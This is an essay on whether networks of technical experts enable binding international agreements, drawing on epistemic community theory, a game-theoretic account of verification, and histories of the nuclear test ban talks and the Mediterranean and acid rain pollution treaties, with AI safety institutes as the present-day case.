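# Can Technical Cooperation Among AI Safety Researchers Lead to Binding Agreements?

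## What it means for an expert network to enable a binding agreement

A technical cooperation network is a group of experts or technical agencies from several countries who work together regularly on shared methods, tests or assessments but cannot bind their governments. Seismologists built one to learn how to detect underground nuclear explosions. Atmospheric scientists worked together on the ozone layer before governments signed treaties to protect it, and bank supervisors on the Basel Committee agreed how much capital banks should hold. A similar network now exists in artificial intelligence (AI). Several governments run AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks, and ten government members formed a network of these institutes in 2024. It is an open question whether such work can lead to a binding agreement, meaning a treaty or other legal commitment that states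 or companies must keep. A supervisory regime, in which national authorities enforce common rules with or without a treaty, would be a looser outcome but would also matter.

People who cite the older cases as precedents for AI tend to conflate three claims. The weakest is that the expert network existed before the agreement. A stronger claim is that the experts' work made the agreement possible or improved it, for instance by giving negotiators a test that both sides trusted. The strongest is that governments would have reached no agreement without the network.

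Timing is easy to establish but proves little, since experts tend to gather around any problem that governments are about to take up. To show contribution, a historian has to trace a particular finding, method or draft into the negotiation. To show necessity, the historian has to judge what would have happened without the network, which usually nobody can do with much confidence. But a government deciding whether to pay for joint AI testing mostly needs to know about contribution.

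### How experts change what governments want

The standard account of expert influence comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. The members share four things:

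- principled beliefs, which are the values that give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem, and so about which policies would help;
- notions of validity, meaning agreed criteria for weighing evidence in their field;
- a common policy enterprise, a set of problems to which they apply their skills in the belief that human welfare will gain.

The definition excludes some groups that might seem to fit. Economists as a whole are a profession rather than an epistemic community because they share methods but not a political aim, though Keynesians might qualify. Lobbyists share an aim but are less committed to their causal beliefs. Haas's test is that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if their causal beliefs failed, whereas an interest group would continue. In the politics of whaling, this test distinguishes the scientists who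 studied whales from the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners.

Haas thought that experts can change what a government wants because states may not know their own interests on technical problems. Many theories of international relations assume that states do know their interests and differ only in their power to pursue them. But a minister who does not know what a pollutant does cannot know whether banning it would serve the country. Officials often fail to notice this gap in their knowledge until a crisis or a scientific discovery exposes it. They then turn to specialists, who explain causes and likely consequences, indicate who would win and lose, and rule out some options. The government may then recognize an interest it did not know it had, and its officials can press the same view on other governments. Some of the specialists also take posts in ministries and international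 secretariats, where their ideas can outlast the crisis.

The expert community can start in a single country. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credited a group of American experts with a key role in creating the shared international understanding of nuclear arms control.

Haas made fairly modest claims about experts' influence. He noted that leaders may seek advice to justify a policy they have already chosen and to spread the blame if it fails, though experts consulted for these reasons sometimes change the policy. He also held that the distribution of power between states strongly affects how much expert advice governments follow. John Ikenberry, a contributor to the special issue, found that economists planning the postwar order could agree only on matters removed from political conflict. Expert consensus can also end a negotiation. When new research on international commodity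 agreements indicated that cooperation would bring no joint gains, the attempt at coordination collapsed.

Later critics thought even this was too generous. Machoň (2023), in *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations*, reports their complaints that scholars often assume experts will have access to decision-makers, and that they overlook experts who favour their own careers or their own countries' strategic interests. In Machoň's own case, space debris, experts had influence, but the United Nations committee on outer space adopted guidelines rather than law. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, tried to repair the concept. According to Machoň, the revised version holds that influence depends mainly on how cohesive the group is, and that cohesion comes from a common professional culture, selective recruitment and training,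 and frequent meetings in person.

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, asked whether AI researchers fit the description, using five conditions from Cross under which experts persuade: (1) the issue is uncertain and prominent; (2) the experts have access to decision-makers; (3) there is good quantitative data, and the experts' goals suit existing institutions; (4) the experts get involved early, or while the questions are still technical; and (5) they are more credible and united than their opponents. Belfield judged that AI researchers broadly met these conditions at the time. He was less sure that they would stay united, especially over military uses, and expected their opportunities for influence to shrink as the subject became more political. He also pointed out that almost all of them were employees, many at large companies. This matters for Haas's test because an employer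 can have a stake in which causal beliefs its staff defend in public.

### Independent scientists and government regulators

Bank supervisors and antitrust officials also work across borders, but they form a different kind of group called a transgovernmental network, in which regulators or agencies of different states cooperate regularly outside formal diplomacy. The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter made the best-known case for such networks in *The Real New World Order* (1997), arguing that the state was separating into courts, regulatory agencies and other working units, each of which dealt directly with its counterparts abroad. The agencies usually sign a memorandum of understanding, a good-faith agreement that is not a treaty and needs no vote in a legislature.

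Regulators in an expert network have authority at home that scientists lack. Slaughter (2004), in *A New World Order*, noted that regulators have only soft power over one another, through information and persuasion, but hold hard power within their own legal systems. A bank supervisor persuaded by colleagues at a meeting may be able to change a rule, whereas a seismologist would still have to convince a minister. AI safety institutes fall between these two types, since their staff are officials but their work is mostly testing and research.

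The legal scholar Kal Raustiala, who studied networks of securities, competition and environmental regulators, saw them as complementing treaties rather than replacing them. According to Slaughter's account of his findings, networks spread rules from stronger states to weaker ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission trained hundreds of foreign officials in its own approach, and where a foreign authority lacked the legal powers to match American practice, the commission generally asked it to obtain new legislation. Raustiala argued that the resulting similarity between national rules often makes it easier to reach more formal agreements, and that better-trained agencies in weak states find it easier to comply with their existing obligations.

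In antitrust, a network looked more like a replacement for a treaty. American officials explicitly promoted one as an alternative to a multilateral competition treaty, because the United States disagreed with many of its trading partners about antitrust policy and had much to lose in a negotiation. The International Competition Network held its first conference in Naples in 2002 and soon had member authorities from more than 65 states. No global competition treaty followed. *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Verdier, 2009) records that attempts to create such a regime had failed periodically since 1947. By contrast, states worried about weapons proliferation created the Australia Group to complement the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, according to an essay published by E-International Relations.

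Technical cooperation does not necessarily lead to a treaty. A powerful state may like a network because it makes a treaty seem less urgent. Slaughter expected networks and traditional international organisations to exist side by side. She conceded that there was not yet systematic evidence for claims about the networks' impact, and her own evidence was clusters of examples.

### Common standards, races and verification

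Pierre-Hugues Verdier, also a legal scholar, thought that the optimists had misjudged which problems a network can solve. He summarised his article's argument in a 2009 post on the law blog Opinio Juris. National regulators answer to legislatures, courts and domestic interests, so they cannot simply pursue the best policy for the world. Most common standards favour some countries over others. Diplomats can settle such conflicts by trading a loss on one issue for a gain on another, but a regulator usually has authority over only one issue. The regulators therefore weaken the standard until all of them can accept it, or the powerful states impose the one they prefer. After adoption, each regulator comes under pressure at home to relax the rules, and the network cannot monitor or punish those who do, so the standard is likely to break down over time.

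Two tables show the distinction Verdier relied on. The numbers are illustrative, and higher numbers are better. Country A's result comes first in each cell. In the first table, two countries choose between technical standards X and Y, and gain only if they choose the same one.

| | B adopts X | B adopts Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts X** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A adopts Y** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a coordination problem. Once both countries have adopted X, neither gains by leaving, so nobody has to enforce anything. Experts can solve it just by recommending X in a way that both governments hear. Verdier accepted that networks do this well, citing securities fraud investigations among developed markets and reviews of international mergers.

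Now suppose that A's firms already use X and B's firms already use Y. Matching on X might then be worth 4 to A and 2 to B, and matching on Y the reverse. Both countries would still prefer a common standard to none, but they will disagree about which one. Technical argument alone does not resolve this conflict over who gains.

In the second table the countries can hold back from developing a dangerous technology or race ahead with it.

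| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if B holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if B races. The same goes for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Expert agreement about the danger does not remove the dilemma, because two governments can hold identical views of the risk and still race.

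Verification can change the result. It means checking, by methods that all parties accept, whether each side is keeping its commitment. Suppose a monitoring system has probability *p* of catching a country that races secretly, early enough for the other side to start racing too. A country that cheats on an honest partner then gets 1 if caught and 4 if not, for an average of 4 − 3*p*. It would get 3 by staying honest, so cheating is the worse choice when *p* is above one third.

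False alarms raise the detection rate the agreement needs. If the system wrongly reports a violation with probability *f* when both sides are honest, and the agreement collapses each time, the expected payoff from honesty falls to 3 − 2*f*, and *p* has to exceed (1 + 2*f*)/3. With a false alarm a quarter of the time, the required detection rate rises from one third to one half. A larger reward for cheating can also raise it. If successful cheating is worth 10 instead of 4, the system has to catch about 78% of violations even with no false alarms.

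Experts can do a good deal about the rates of detection and false alarms. A technical trial, a joint rehearsal of a monitoring system before any agreement requires it, lets both sides estimate these rates from the same data. Experts can do much less about the size of the prize, or about whether a government would act on evidence of a violation. Good verification makes restraint stable once each side expects it of the other, but it does not guarantee restraint. If A expects B to race anyway, A gets only *p* on average by holding back, which is less than the 1 it gets by racing. Verification therefore brings the race closer to a coordination problem, where networks are more useful.

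The checking may itself endanger the parties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes Ding's study of US cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Useful help with the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

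*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), a defense of networks posted on the same blog, objected that Verdier held networks to a standard of compliance that treaties also fail to meet, and that broad institutions such as the United Nations are often inactive because they include so many states. It also defended coordination, arguing that parties sign contracts because both expect to benefit, and that specialists may notice an opportunity for mutual benefit sooner than diplomats do. These are fair points about regulation in general, but they do less to answer the objection about races. The reply also admitted that networks do not work when people would most like them to, as in the financial crisis then under way, when the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, had taken over from the committees of regulators.

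For AI, a lot therefore depends on which table describes the problem. Agreeing how to measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon looks like the choice of a common standard. Agreeing to limit how capable models may become looks much more like the race. Success in agreeing on measurements is therefore weak evidence that an agreement on limits is possible.

### Rival explanations

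Even where a treaty followed years of expert work, something else may have produced it. The simplest alternative explanation is that governments agree when the strongest among them see an advantage in it, and experts fill in the details. Power also operates within expert groups, and *Regulatory Networks* (Newman and Zaring 2013), a literature review, found that international relations scholars pay particular attention to it. Hatz reports a comparison by Boudreaux and colleagues that fits the explanation based on state power. The Soviet Union rejected the postwar Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear technology because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and both wanted to stop other states from acquiring the bomb.

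Another possible explanation for an agreement is industry interest. Companies may support a common rule because it burdens their competitors or opens foreign markets. They may also weaken a rule from within. Capture means that an industry or government with a stake in the outcome controls an expert body's agenda, evidence or conclusions. A captured network can look productive while the regulated companies decide what it produces. Verdier thought banks had essentially driven the second Basel accord on bank capital.

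Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, that durable international rules follow disasters more often than foresight. Their examples include the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the financial crisis of 2007–08. Experts had long understood the risks in both cases, but governments acted only after the failure. For AI, they expected the rivalry between the United States and China to block enforceable agreements until a crisis made doing nothing more harmful.

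The crisis explanation is partly compatible with the expert explanation. Wilkinson and colleagues also found that governments respond best to a crisis when institutions, technical expertise and monitoring already exist, and Haas thought that a shock often leads officials to consult experts. A crisis may explain when governments acted, while earlier technical work explains what they agreed to. This supports the claim that experts contribute to agreements, but it counts against at least the strong form of the claim that they are necessary, because frightened governments might well have signed a worse agreement without them.

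Choosing cases by their fame makes it harder to judge whether expert networks enable agreements. Cross complained that most research on epistemic communities had looked narrowly at groups of scientists, in single case studies. Suppose that ten treaties each followed a decade of expert cooperation, but forty other networks did comparable work without producing a treaty. The success rate would be one in five, and even that would mean little without the rate for similar problems where no network existed. Haas recommended comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, comparing policy before and after their involvement, and asking which plausible outcomes their influence had ruled out. With a single worldwide treaty, there may be no unaffected country to compare. The best remaining evidence is often a government that changed its position soon after a technical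 result and whose own records show that the result was part of its reasons.

### Six questions for each case

Six questions help to separate these explanations. No single answer settles a case.

1. Did governments ask for the work? If they did, somebody was waiting for the answer. But leaders may also have commissioned it to delay a decision or to justify one they had already made.
2. Were rivals' experts inside the network? A finding that comes from one side alone is easy for the other to dismiss as a bargaining position.
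3. Did the experts test a method jointly? Shared opinions about a danger do not tell anyone how often a monitoring system misses violations or raises false alarms. A joint trial can.
4. Who controlled access to the evidence? A company or government that can withhold data can shape the conclusions without arguing against them. This is an acute problem for AI, where, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out, private companies control most of the relevant data on capabilities and failures.
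5. Was there a route to negotiators? Experts might sit on national delegations, brief diplomats or report to a body that drafts treaty text. Without some such route, even excellent work may reach nobody with authority to use it.
6. Did the decisive states want a deal? These are the states whose refusal would make an agreement pointless. If they wanted one from the start, the experts may have improved the terms without being the reason that an agreement existed. If they never wanted one, good technical work probably could not have saved it. The most informative cases are those in which a decisive state was undecided, or changed its mind, while the experts were at work.

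## Scientists and the partial nuclear test ban, 1955 to 1973

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto, signed by Albert Einstein and others, calling on scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. The organisers planned to meet in India, but the Suez crisis prevented it. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, paid for a conference in July 1957 in his home town of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?* puts the attendance at 22 scientists. Thinkers Lodge's *Statement of International Meeting* (1957) names 20 attendees from ten countries, including six Americans, three Soviet citizens and one participant from China.

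The meeting grew into the Pugwash Conferences, a series of private talks whose participants spoke only for themselves. In *Scientific Culture and Its Role in International Negotiations*, Gottstein (2003) explained that these talks reached governments because many participants advised ministers or held high office at some point and could pass on what they had heard. He also credited Pugwash with helping to prepare five arms control treaties, including the test ban of 1963. But his account relies partly on Pugwash's description of itself. The records of the official technical talks are much better evidence for the test ban.

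### The Conference of Experts, 1958

The United States had argued since 1946 that an arms agreement was worthless without a way to check it, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first. President Eisenhower refused to hold political talks on nuclear testing until scientists had agreed on a monitoring system. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that technical experts could not solve political problems, but agreed in May 1958 to send scientists to Geneva, according to *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998).

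At the conference, which ran from 1 July to 21 August 1958, experts from four Western and four Eastern countries studied how to detect violations of a possible agreement to stop testing. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history based on the negotiating records and interviews with participants, shows that the Americans received little guidance. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told them to treat the job as purely scientific, while the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat. Nobody told the Americans how large an undetected explosion the United States could tolerate.

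The experts agreed on four basic methods of detection. Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account that the CIA later declassified, gives their estimates. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15.)

- Sound waves would reveal a one-kiloton explosion in the air up to an altitude of at least 30 kilometres. In the oceans, instruments could pick up even small explosions 10,000 kilometres away.
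- Radioactive debris would reach ground posts 5 to 20 days after an explosion in the lower atmosphere. Aircraft could collect better samples within two to five days.
- Radio signals from an explosion travel far, but beyond about 1,000 kilometres they are hard to tell from lightning.
- Seismic waves, which travel through the earth, were the only means of first detecting a deep underground explosion.

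The first serious political dispute was over aircraft. The Soviet delegation, which feared spying, insisted that ground posts were enough. After several weeks it agreed that a country's own aircraft could make occasional sampling flights over its territory, on routes fixed in advance and with foreign observers on board. Scoville saw this as a major concession and as evidence that the Soviet Union wanted an agreed report.

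Underground explosions were much harder to identify, because earthquakes also produce seismic waves. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the first movement at every station should be a push away from the source. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, so the first movement is a push at some stations and a pull at others. A clear pull therefore marks an event as an earthquake. The Western scientists wanted five control posts to record a clear first movement from each event. Small events give weak signals that disappear in background noise, so a system that can identify smaller explosions needs more posts.

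The delegations considered three designs. The estimates in the table, including the one for the Soviet design, are Western.

| Design | Control posts | Estimated performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 | identifies 5% of explosions of 1 kiloton, 50% at 5 kilotons, 90% at 20 kilotons |
| American | about 650 | identifies 90% of explosions of 1 kiloton |
| British, adopted with small changes | 160–170 on land, about 10 ships | identifies 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, and few of those equal to 1 kiloton |

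The choice among the designs depended on how much cheating a government could tolerate, which seismologists could not determine. James Fisk, who led the Western delegation, asked Washington whether the risk in the third design was acceptable but could not get an assurance that it was. The experts adopted that design anyway. Scoville estimated that it would have put 15 to 20 posts inside the Soviet Union, each with 30 or more staff.

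The evidence for the underground part was also thin. It came almost entirely from one American test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier explosion in Nevada in September 1957. Neither side would disclose how well its secret detection network worked, and the two never ran a joint trial.

### From unexplained events to inspections

A system that identified 90% of the stronger earthquakes would leave 10% unexplained. The experts estimated that this 10% would amount to 20 to 100 events a year on the continents, which implies a total of roughly 200 to 1,000. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a presentation by an Italian seismologist who took part in later talks, attributes the low estimate to the Soviet side and the high one to the Americans.

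Only an on-site inspection could show whether one of these events had been a nuclear test. The seismic record would narrow the location to an area of 40 to 80 square miles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*. Inspectors would then have to look for mine shafts, fresh excavations or traces of heavy transport, and perhaps drill hundreds of feet for radioactive material. After the Rainier test, investigators took more than two months to find any radioactive material, even though they knew exactly where the bomb had gone off.

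The system the experts had agreed on would, in effect, produce lists of suspicious places, many of them in the Soviet Union. Their report allowed an international body to send inspectors to these places, but did not settle who could order a visit or whether the host country could refuse.

Even so, the report changed American policy almost immediately. American officials had long named controls as the main obstacle to disarmament, so refusing talks became awkward once the scientists had agreed on controls. On 22 August, the day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban on the basis of the report and to suspend American tests for a year when the talks began. He did so even though the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, opposed a test ban as a separate measure. This is strong evidence that the experts contributed at least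 to the opening of negotiations.

### New data and the hidden explosion

In October 1958, just before the pause in testing, the United States set off seven more underground explosions, five of which produced useful seismic data. On 5 January 1959 American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that the first movement was a less reliable guide than the experts had thought. Earthquakes matching an explosion of a given size also seemed to be about twice as common. The agreed network's threshold would now be about 20 kilotons instead of 5, unless governments accepted more posts and inspections. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records Fisk telling officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's.

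The Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, replied that new information could always turn up and that political talks needed a fixed basis. His objection was reasonable because, while a scientist can easily revise an estimate, both governments had begun to negotiate from these numbers. The revision also looked to the Soviet side like a demand for more access to its territory.

Soviet scientists agreed to discuss the data only in November 1959. Barth, who used the verbatim records of the meetings, found that the two delegations drew different lines through the measurements. If *Y* is the yield in kilotons, *M* the seismic magnitude and log the logarithm to base ten, their formulas were:

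- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The two formulas agree at about 45 kilotons, so the choice between them hardly mattered for large explosions. At one kiloton, the American formula gives magnitude 3.65 and the Soviet formula 4.2. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so this gap greatly changed the estimated number of earthquakes that could hide a test. The 1958 experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now said 25,000, while the Soviet delegation's final figure was 3,000.

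Much of the difference came from decisions about which data to trust. The Soviet seismologists left out readings taken 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres from an explosion, where they thought signals were unreliable. They also left out two Californian stations that gave low values, while the Americans kept all the data. For one 22-kiloton test, the Soviet average magnitude was 5.1 and the American average was 4.8. The Soviet side also attacked the American seismograph because it did not exactly match the 1958 specification. Barth found no sign that either government had ordered its scientists to distort the evidence, but the scientists divided by nationality on every disputed point.

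The dispute over decoupling, a method of muffling an explosion, partly counters the suspicion that scientists just argued for the policy they preferred. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong seismic wave. If the bomb explodes in a large enough cavity, the pressure spreads over the walls and much less of the energy enters the ground as a wave. Physicists at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion might look like a one-kiloton explosion.

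Albert Latter, who helped to develop the theory, opposed a test ban. The physicist Hans Bethe supported one, and had presented a paper at the 1958 conference arguing that decoupling would not work. In 1959 both men defended the theory. Bethe had changed his mind, even though the theory weakened the case for the ban he supported. The Soviet experts rejected the theory, and one suggested that a cavity might even strengthen the signal. The meeting ended in December, about sixteen months after the experts' report, without an agreed conclusion.

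An experiment might have helped, but the pause in testing, which the 1958 report had done much to bring about, ruled out new underground explosions until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The United States planned a series of cavity tests in 1960, but Jacobson and Stein record that by September 1965 it had not yet fired a nuclear device in a cavity for this purpose.

The experts of 1958 may have underrated the network they designed. Console, drawing on a 1996 study by Richards and Zavales, reports that comparison with other networks suggests it could have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3. By the American formula, that is roughly 0.2 kilotons for an unmuffled explosion. Nobody built the network, and decoupling would have remained a problem, but the pessimism of 1959 now seems about as poorly founded as the earlier optimism.

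### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

Diplomats in Geneva had been arguing about control of the system since late 1958. The Soviet Union wanted all important decisions to require the consent of the three nuclear powers, which would have let it block inspections of its territory. It also wanted its own citizens to run the posts on its soil, at first with one foreign controller at each and later with four or five. The Western governments wanted international staff and inspections that the suspected country could not veto.

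The obvious compromise was a quota, under which each nuclear power would admit a fixed number of inspections a year. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering two or three and the United States was asking for seven. The gap looks small, and either number is hard to justify from the seismology. Suppose a country has 40 unexplained earthquakes in a year and carries out one secret test. If inspectors choose among the 41 events at random, and always find the evidence when they visit the right place, seven inspections catch the test about 17% of the time and three catch it about 7%. Both are well below the one-third that was enough to deter cheating in the simple race described earlier. Inspectors would pick the most suspicious events, so their odds would be better, but how much better depended on judgements that the experts had failed to agree on.

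The five-kiloton Gnome test in New Mexico in December 1961 showed another difficulty. Distant stations detected the explosion, which encouraged supporters of a ban. But American scientists' seismic readings placed it 80 miles underground, when the real depth was 1,200 feet. They would have called it an earthquake if they had not already known it was an explosion. The true site also lay outside the area that inspectors could have searched under the American negotiating position at the time.

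The United States put more than $50 million into detection research in fiscal years 1960 and 1961 alone. In August 1962, citing the results, it offered to accept fewer inspections and fewer detection stations, and to let national staff run the stations under international supervision. The Soviet Union dismissed these changes as details because the United States still insisted on the principle of compulsory inspection.

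By then neither government had much faith in expert meetings. Jacobson and Stein report that American policy-makers doubted whether scientists could act apolitically in such a charged setting, and in July 1962 the United States ruled out another technical working group. Soviet diplomats had been embarrassed when they had to retract positions their scientists had taken in an earlier seismic research group.

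A ban that left out underground tests avoided this problem. In July 1962, Brazil's delegate to the disarmament talks suggested concentrating on tests in the atmosphere and outer space, and other countries without nuclear weapons took up the idea. On 27 August, the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties. One banned all tests and required inspections, while the other banned only tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and set up no international controls. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, had the same scope as the second draft.

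How much of this was the scientists' doing? Barth credits the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 with moving both sides to make a serious effort. That may well explain the timing, but the partial draft was on the table seven weeks before the crisis. The technical talks help to explain its content, since the experts had found common ground on explosions in the air and the oceans and had quarrelled over those underground. (They had made no recommendation on detection at very high altitudes, so the fit is imperfect.)

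Fear of fallout explains which tests the treaty banned almost as well as the limits of verification do. Open-air tests spread radioactive material around the world, while a well-contained underground test does not. Brazil's delegate described the tests he wanted to stop as the most dangerous and the most disturbing to the public. A treaty aimed only at fallout would therefore have banned nearly the same tests as one limited to what governments could verify from a distance.

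The nuclear powers also gave up little under the partial ban. The United States had carried out 43 underground tests between the autumn of 1961 and the middle of 1962, and could continue testing underground. France, which was building its own arsenal, had refused to join the talks. The experts probably contributed to the treaty by showing which tests would be hard to police, but it is difficult to argue that they were necessary. They may even have done some harm to efforts toward a comprehensive ban by giving diplomats a fixed set of numbers based on a single explosion.

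### American ideas and the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against incoming nuclear missiles. American strategists had argued that such defences could make both superpowers less safe. If one could shield its cities from retaliation, the other would have to build more missiles to get through, and in a crisis each might fear that the other would strike first. Adler argued that American experts developed this theory in the United States, that their government adopted it as a basis for negotiation, and that it then spread to the Soviet Union.

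There were channels through which it could have spread. At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who had attended the first Pugwash meeting, chaired a Soviet-American study group that met for ten years from 1965. The physicist Richard Garwin recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that the group sometimes met at the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Adler also points to a burst of Soviet articles in 1964 and 1965 on possible changes in military doctrine.

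Other evidence suggests that Soviet leaders were slow to accept the idea, or had different reasons for signing. In November 1964, months after Udaipur, the Soviet Union paraded what appeared to be its own anti-missile system. RAND analysts in the early 1960s found that Soviet military planners seemed uninterested in the American approach to arms control. Adler himself lists several other Soviet motives for a strategic arms treaty: the American lead in technology, new missiles with multiple warheads, a wish for recognition as an equal, better relations with the West, and savings for the civilian economy.

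American support for the treaty also rested on more than one theory. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's creators and supporters used it to pursue disarmament, stability and national advantage at once. James Cameron, a researcher at King's College London, notes that the 1972 agreements fitted the vision of Thomas Schelling, the economist who did much to develop the theory of stability. That fit does not show that the theory led to the agreements.

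Historians of Pugwash have been fairly cautious about its influence. Kubbig (1998) found that the conferences mattered as a forum for communication but had clear limits. The case study *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* suggests that the discussions, if they had any effect, made Soviet negotiators more willing to propose broad limits, but doubts that the treaty depended on them. This seems about right. The Soviet Union did change its position while the experts were talking, which makes the case more informative than most. A Soviet record giving the American argument as a reason for the change would be much stronger evidence than the overlap in dates.

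### Seismologists start again

Underground testing continued after 1963, and seismologists kept working on detection. In 1969 prominent specialists from ten countries, four of which had nuclear weapons, assessed how well seismic monitoring could work. Their study, *Seismic Methods for Monitoring Underground Explosions*, came out under the name of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). According to Console, they concluded that explosions of 10 kilotons or more were easy to detect anywhere, and that those between 1 and 10 kilotons were detectable in most regions, depending on the geology. Explosions below one kiloton were difficult to detect, especially if muffled. They thought that 50 to 100 high-quality stations could be enough, compared with about 170 posts in the 1958 design.

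Governments occasionally sent experts to Geneva after that. At a meeting on 10 July 1973, held under the main multilateral disarmament conference, delegations from Sweden, the United States, Canada, Japan and Italy submitted papers on seismic monitoring. In one paper, the American delegation commented on a Japanese paper about how to determine seismic magnitudes, a subject on which the experts had disagreed in 1959.

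Two young researchers from the Swedish defence research establishment, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, became convinced that occasional meetings would never produce a concrete result. They wanted a permanent group to work on the problem continuously, with a clear mandate from governments and a consistent agenda. The conference created one, the Group of Scientific Experts, in July 1976.

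## Environmental scientists and pollution treaties, 1972 to 1992

Mediterranean governments adopted a convention against pollution of their shared sea in February 1976, five months before diplomats in Geneva created the permanent seismic group. Treaties of this kind were fairly new. The United Nations had held its first large conference on the environment in Stockholm in 1972, and that year it founded the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to monitor and assess the state of the global environment.

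While the seismologists had to show that a monitoring system could catch a government that cheated, environmental scientists mostly faced earlier questions, such as where the pollution came from and whom it harmed. Governments often did not know the answers, and Haas expected experts to have the most influence when that was the case.

### Ecologists around the Mediterranean

The Mediterranean coastal states adopted the Mediterranean Action Plan under UNEP's guidance in 1975. It had a legal part, the Barcelona Convention of 1976, and a research programme called MEDPOL. Tar was visible on the beaches, but the region had almost no marine science, and its few laboratories measured pollution in different ways. In MEDPOL's first phase, from 1976 to 1980, most of the effort went into building research centres and training scientists. The programme also aimed to have the laboratories use the same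 techniques.

*Do regimes matter?* (Haas, 1989) argued that the Mediterranean Action Plan gave power to a group of ecological experts, who then led their governments to pursue new aims. It found that coastal states whose ministries employed the ecologists took stronger measures against pollution. The order of events partly supports this argument. The first two protocols, adopted with the Barcelona Convention, covered dumping from ships and aircraft and emergencies such as oil spills, because governments knew too little about pollution from the land to negotiate over it. After several years of research, the governments drafted a third protocol, which covered rivers, coastal outfalls and pollution carried through the air. Eleven coastal states signed it in Athens on 17 May 1980, according to the European Commission (1981), which took part in the talks.

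Haas's comparison between countries is the right kind of test, but it does not show whether hiring ecologists led governments to control pollution. A government that already cared about its beaches may have been more likely to do both.

A different objection is that the agreements did little for the sea. Kütting points out in *Distinguishing Between Institutional and Environmental Effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements* that the 1980 protocol contained no emission limits, only a promise to adopt guidelines on them gradually. Its lists of substances came from European Community law and a similar agreement for the north-east Atlantic, so MEDPOL's findings had little effect on them. The early protocols also left out the oil that tankers routinely discharged when loading and unloading, although oil was the main worry at the time.

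Governments also interfered with the research. Haas himself reported that MEDPOL completed only two of the 13 projects it had agreed on by 1976. France, a major funder, blocked money for studies that might have undercut its position in the talks on land-based pollution, including work on how pollutants travel through the atmosphere. The experts probably did widen what governments were willing to sign, but a state with a stake in the results could still decide what they studied.

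### Acid rain and the blame matrices

In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén wrote in a newspaper that the nations of Europe were waging chemical warfare on one another. Rain and lakes in Sweden were becoming more acidic, and he blamed sulphur dioxide from power stations and factories, much of it from abroad. His data came largely from rain-sampling networks. A Swedish researcher had set up the first of these in 1947 to find out how much the atmosphere fertilised crops.

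Sweden took the matter to the OECD, an organisation of industrial countries. Most members of its air pollution committee thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. According to *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019), the Swedish delegate was about to lose the argument when he mentioned that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had travelled between continents. The committee then agreed to look into acid rain.

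Eleven countries joined the resulting study. They listed their emissions and measured sulphur in the air and in rain, and modellers calculated how much of each country's sulphur came down in each of the others. The researchers called the tables of results "blame matrices". They concluded in 1977 that emissions from other European countries measurably affected the air in every country in Europe. That year a permanent programme, EMEP, extended the monitoring across the continent, including the communist countries. Eastern and Western governments signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in 1979 and made EMEP part of it, but the convention set no limits on emissions.

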